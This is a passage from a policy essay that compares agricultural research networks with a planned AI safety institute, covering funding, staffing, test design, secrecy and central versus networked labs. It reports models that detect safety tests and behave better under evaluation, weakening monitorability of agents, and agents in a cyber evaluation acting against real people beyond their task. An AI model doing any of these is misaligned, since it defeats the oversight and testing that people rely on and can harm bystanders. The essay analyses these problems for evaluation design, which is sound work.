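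The director might respond by asking the ministry to submit the detector to the half-yearly programme meeting, where it would compete with other uses of 6 million dollars. Outside projects should also pay for the shared services they use. Suppose the hub's software and secure computing cost 3 million dollars a year, about 6 per cent of the network's total funding. A 6 per cent charge on the partners' 12 million would raise 720,000 dollars and stop the common plan from subsidising other funders' projects.

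A partner may start a project outside the plan because it has found a problem that the hub overlooked, and some of the best ideas will probably start this way. At each meeting, the partners could review the list of outside projects and decide which to adopt. If several laboratories have independently begun work on the same thing, the plan is probably out of date. The hub should also count the staff time spent on outside projects, because 18 of them might occupy two researchers or twenty.

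#### People and data

The institute has 60 posts at the hub, and its core money pays for about 60 more at the partners. An average vacancy rate doesn't show where the gaps are. If ten of the 18 empty posts in the third year are at two universities, slow hiring there is the likely cause. If they are all in the team that tests unreleased models, developers are probably offering much higher salaries, and the hub may soon be unable to do this testing, which nobody else in the network can do.

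The hub should also record how long staff have been in their jobs, because the two agencies in Kansas City returned to their earlier staffing levels before they regained the experience they had lost. If 30 of the institute's 102 remaining staff joined within the past year, nearly a third are still learning how the tests work, even if every vacancy is filled next month.

Late data is probably the most useful of the four signs because it takes no extra work to collect and shows which work partners put first. The ten evaluation partners each run three tests in each of two yearly rounds, so 60 sets of results are due every year. Suppose five of the partners have large outside contracts and account for 12 of the 15 late sets. Those five are late with 40 per cent of their results, and the other five with 10 per cent. The outside work is then a more likely cause than difficult tests or bad software,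 and the hub should ask those five what they would need to give the joint round priority.

#### Keeping the figures honest

A hub could easily make all four figures look better without improving anything else. CGIAR did this in the 1990s when it relabelled special projects as part of its approved programme. A hub could redefine the common plan to include whatever partners were already doing, abolish posts it couldn't fill, or move its deadlines. It should therefore fix the definitions at the start and have somebody outside the hub, perhaps the national audit office, calculate the figures. If a definition has to change, the institute should publish the figure under both definitions for two years.

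When the figures do get worse, money is likely to work better than orders. McCalla suggested giving centres more unrestricted funding the more they shared, and letting those that merged their offices or boards keep the savings and receive a matching sum from the Fund. In the example institute, two university partners might save 200,000 dollars a year by forming a joint testing team. The hub could let them spend the savings on research of their choice and add another 200,000 dollars a year for three years, at a total cost to the hub of 600,000 dollars. Both partners would then have a reason to suggest another merger.

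## Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

CGIAR has been reorganising itself for fifty years, and its research kept producing benefits throughout. An AI safety network probably couldn't reorganise for that long without its research suffering, because the models it studies change within months.

### Decades and months

*Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) explains that spending on agricultural research takes years to affect productivity, but the effect can then last a long time. *R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) uses long-run American data to compare the main ways of modelling this delay. Its preferred model spreads the effect of one year's spending over 50 years, rising from zero to a peak and then tailing off. The paper rejects the models that economists mostly use for industrial research. Part of the delay arises because farmers take time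 to adopt new crops. According to the slides *Global and U.S. Trends in Agricultural R&D*, they took 19 years to plant hybrids on 80 per cent of American maize land, and 13 years to do the same with genetically engineered maize.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the number of hours a skilled person needs to do it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it roughly triples between two half-yearly programme meetings and grows tenfold during a one-year project. It would double 13 times in the four years that India's maize project took to release its first hybrids.

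The trend has held up fairly well to checking. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google measured on its own. But even if the doubling time were a year, by the end of a four-year project models would be completing tasks 16 times as long as at the start.

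The pace of AI development also raises the yearly benefit a finding must bring to cover its cost. Suppose a finding costs 1 million dollars, and the hub discounts future benefits at 10 per cent a year. If the benefits start after five years and then last for 30, as they might in farming, they must be worth about 171,000 dollars a year. If they start at once but a new model makes the finding useless after two years, they must be worth about 576,000 dollars a year. The high returns to farm research are therefore weak evidence that safety research will pay, and a hub has much more to lose from slow delivery than an experiment station does.

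Some of a safety network's products last longer than others. If a product loses half its usefulness over a fixed period, its half-life, the share left after a delay is

2^(−delay ÷ half-life).

The half-lives below are invented.

| Product | Half-life | Left after 3 months | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's test score | 6 months | 71% | 2% |
| A set of test questions | 18 months | 89% | 25% |
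| Testing software | 5 years | 97% | 66% |

India's rice project normally tests an entry for three years. A hub could take nearly that long to develop its software, but a model's score would be almost worthless if it arrived after three years. A five-year plan that names the tests to run therefore doesn't make sense. Steady core funding still does, because it pays for people and tools that remain useful through several generations of models.

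The Indian government has already struggled to keep pace with AI. On 8 October 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused mainly on safety, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, although months earlier the government had said it did not yet need one covering all sectors, as EconoTimes reported in *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper had still not appeared in early December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

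It is reasonable for a ministry to rewrite a paper that recent events have made out of date, but AI models will keep changing, and a ministry that waits for them to stop may never publish. A short, dated paper with a promise to revise it every six months would probably work better. The same ministry oversees the future safety institute, whose testing rules could easily stall in the same way.

### One model in many places

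Breeders work in many places because soils and climates differ, whereas a developer sells much the same model in Chennai, Toronto and Nairobi. If the model can help someone design a weapon in one city, it can do so in the others, so one laboratory can find the fault for everyone. The estimated advantage of Embrapa's scattered centres depends on research being less useful where soil and climate differ, but a finding about a fault in the model itself is just as useful wherever that model is sold.

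Uniformity allows a single weakness to cause widespread damage. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the hybrids shared one inherited weakness. A fault in a popular AI model could likewise reach hospitals in every district in the same week. This is a reason to test the most widely used models first, wherever the testers work.

AI differs from place to place mostly in how people use it. Language is the obvious example, but testing AI in different languages may require speakers more than laboratories in different places. In June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a benchmark, covering text and speech in five languages, that tests whether AI systems say they are AI when a user asks. A central team can build such a test if it hires or consults people who speak the languages well.

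Law varies by country, and sometimes by state, so the same answer about copyright or patients' records can be lawful in one place and not in another. Lawyers can settle much of that without fieldwork. Sectors vary in what counts as a serious mistake. Deployment is the most local factor, meaning the instructions, software, records and staff around a model once an organisation has installed it. Two hospitals can use the same model and have quite different accidents, because one lets it write directly into patients' files and the other has a nurse check every line.

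A hub can find out which kind of fault it has by trying to reproduce it in two places, first with the bare model and then in another organisation's set-up. If the fault appears with the bare model, the developer should fix it, and further local research on it is mostly wasted. If it appears only in the first organisation's set-up, a partner who knows that organisation should deal with it. If it appears in both set-ups but not with the bare model, it probably comes from software they share.

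The comparison therefore supports local testing, at least for systems in use, but gives little support for having every region do its own original research on models.

### Models that recognise a test

A wheat plant grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect and then behave differently in daily use.

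More laboratories cannot correct this. For an average over several laboratories,

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of laboratories.

Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable when it recognises a test, and 85 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 60 per cent of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test, its average score will be 91 per cent, a bias of 6 percentage points over the true figure of 85 for daily use. If single laboratories' scores also vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, the typical error is about 8.5 points with one laboratory and 6.2 with twelve, and adding more laboratories can't bring it below 6.

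Crop trials become more trustworthy when every centre follows the same plan, but a common protocol may make the bias in AI tests worse, because a model may more easily recognise a test whose format never changes. Crop trials use code numbers to hide the variety from the tester, while AI testers also have to hide from the model that it is being tested. A hub should probably keep the scoring rules fixed and vary the setting of the tasks, even though this makes the results somewhat less comparable.

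Car testing is a closer precedent than farming for AI systems that can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to score a random sample of real use by the same rules as the test and compare the results. Hospitals would have to agree to this, and patients' names would have to be removed, so partners the hospitals already trust are well placed to do it. The agricultural practice of checking advice on working farms therefore applies to AI better than the controlled trial does.

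Monitoring AI systems in use is also getting harder. Developers commonly use a second AI model to monitor what an AI agent does or the reasoning it writes down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as the extent to which someone can catch an agent doing something undesirable. They tracked the properties that make this possible in the British institute's tests of unreleased models and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In May the institute had published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues forecast such a decline, drawing on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, universities and non-profits.

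Pests and diseases do react to agricultural research. They evolve to overcome resistant varieties, so breeders must keep working just to maintain yields. People who attack AI safeguards adapt similarly, and a hub should expect to spend money every year replacing defences that used to work. But an AI model may also behave better when it is being tested, and breeders never had to design their trials around that possibility because pests and diseases don't do this.

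### Findings that have to stay secret

Agricultural research is useful only if people hear about its findings, whereas some AI findings would do harm if they were widely known. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

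The companies did tell people to move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. An extension agent can pass on such advice without knowing the reason for it. But farmers believed Seaman Knapp because they could see the crop, whereas weaknesses that must stay secret can't be demonstrated in public. The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). Partial disclosure can therefore itself do damage, even when the threat is not immediate.

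Commercial secrets cause a related problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, was published without a majority of its most informative evidence. Anthropic had redacted that evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such disclosure is less useful than the evidence, but much better than publishing an incomplete report without saying so.

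A hub could copy this arrangement in its own notices. A notice about a secret fault might say which products are affected, what users should do and by when, and which outside expert has seen the evidence. It should also set a date for reconsidering whether to publish the details, perhaps six months away. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, so a hub can't assume that others will take long to find the fault.

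Most findings don't need these restrictions. Learning why its software drops allergies from patients' notes helps a hospital a great deal and is of almost no use to an attacker. The Hatch Act's requirement to publish a quarterly bulletin remains a good rule for such faults. The hub should have to justify every exception, because officials will otherwise find secrecy convenient.

Secrecy does weaken the case for a network wherever it applies. If each laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a dangerous finding in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent with one laboratory. With the example institute's hub and 12 partners it is

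1 − 0.98¹³ = 23 per cent.

### A few developers and millions of users

India has more than 140 million farm holdings, so its agricultural network has to persuade millions of people, none of whom can block the research. In AI, a few developers hold the leading models, and any of them can refuse to let anyone look for faults. Extension can't do much about a fault in the model itself, which the developer has to correct, but it can still help with faults in how hospitals have set the model up.

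Agricultural research offers few lessons about getting access to AI models. Public breeders mostly began with seed that they or farmers already had, and they could buy a competitor's variety at a shop. The closest parallel is India's crop trials, which companies enter because official approval helps them sell seed. A government could give AI companies a similar incentive by buying only models that the hub has tested. This would work best for a large buyer, so a small country might need to join with others.

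Partners have more freedom with models whose weights can be downloaded, because a university can study them without asking anyone. AISI, the British institute, found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. A network without access to the leading companies would therefore be working with models less than a year behind theirs, at least on cyber tasks.

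The comparison with farmers holds better for open-weight models. The owner of a downloaded model can copy it, alter it and pass it on without going back to the developer, much as a farmer can with saved wheat seed. When a tester finds a fault, the developer can publish a better version but can't replace the copies already in use. The hub then has to reach thousands of separate users, much as a county agent has to reach farmers, so the lessons of agricultural extension apply almost unchanged.

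### Nothing to weigh

Crop breeders can weigh a harvest, and five tonnes of wheat is twice as much as two and a half in any year or country. Yield therefore gives them a common unit for most arguments, though other traits matter too. The pearl millet ICTP 8203, for example, matured early and succeeded despite its low yield.

Even AI capability, which is easier to measure than safety, has no such unit. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. METR tried to find a more natural scale by measuring task length, based on how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this scale on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take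 people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would not change the doubling time.

Safety is worse, because success consists largely of things that don't happen. If a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about

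3 ÷ n.

If 300 tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure, all of them representative of real use and none of them detected as tests by the model. Combining different harms into one figure is also a problem, because somebody has to decide how many leaked medical records are as bad as one successful fraud.

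A hub also cannot yet leave AI to design better measures. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The economists' methods therefore only partly apply to AI safety. The break-even rule works for missing allergies, which a nurse can count and an economist can roughly price, as well as for fraud losses and staff hours spent correcting errors. It fails for the chance that AI systems escape human control, because every number in that calculation is a guess. A hub should report specific failures, each in its own units, rather than publish a single safety score, which ministers would like but developers would soon learn to raise. An overall comparison of benefits and costs, like the one for Embrapa, may never be possible for a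 safety institute.

### The case for one central laboratory

Several of these differences favour doing all the research in one central laboratory. Such a laboratory can change its plans on the day a new model appears. In a network that meets every six months, a problem waits an average of three months for the next meeting, by which time models can complete tasks almost 1.8 times as long. A single laboratory also has only one set of secrets to guard, and most faults in a model that is used everywhere need to be found only once.

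Staff numbers also support the argument. At the hub's cost per person, the example institute's whole budget would employ 150 people. The network has about 160, but its director can give orders only to the 60 at the hub. Many directors would gladly accept ten fewer staff if they could direct all of them.

Britain has come closest to trying it. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also works closely with the national cybersecurity and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Twelve universities would probably not do this work as well.

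An accident at the institute supports both sides. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of the institute's teams then tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they designed tests. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its evaluations. A university group would have struggled to make those changes, and would probably have had weaker security to begin with. But during the pause Britain's main public laboratory for this work was not running those tests, and a country with only one such laboratory has nowhere else to run them.

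The case for a central laboratory is strongest for unreleased models, dangerous tests and urgent work, which the example institute already assigns to its hub or covers with short contracts. The case is much weaker for studying how clinics, courts and schools use AI. A team in the capital could test the model on its own thoroughly and still not know that nurses in one district paste two patients' notes into the same window. Hiring people to find this out would mean building regional offices, when the universities already have people there who know the hospitals.

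A single laboratory also has nobody to check its results. The gap between the British and American scores on the same reading test was discovered only because two institutes ran the test. A central laboratory could recover part of what a network offers by setting up two separate teams or exchanging tests with a foreign institute. But the staff would still share an employer, and a minister who disliked their findings would have only one director to replace.

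The argument for partners depends heavily on their finding faults that a central team would miss. A hub could test this by sending its own staff to five hospitals for a month and asking partners to examine five similar ones with the same budget and models. If the two groups found much the same faults, the hub could bring most of the partners' testing in-house and keep only enough outside testers to check its work.
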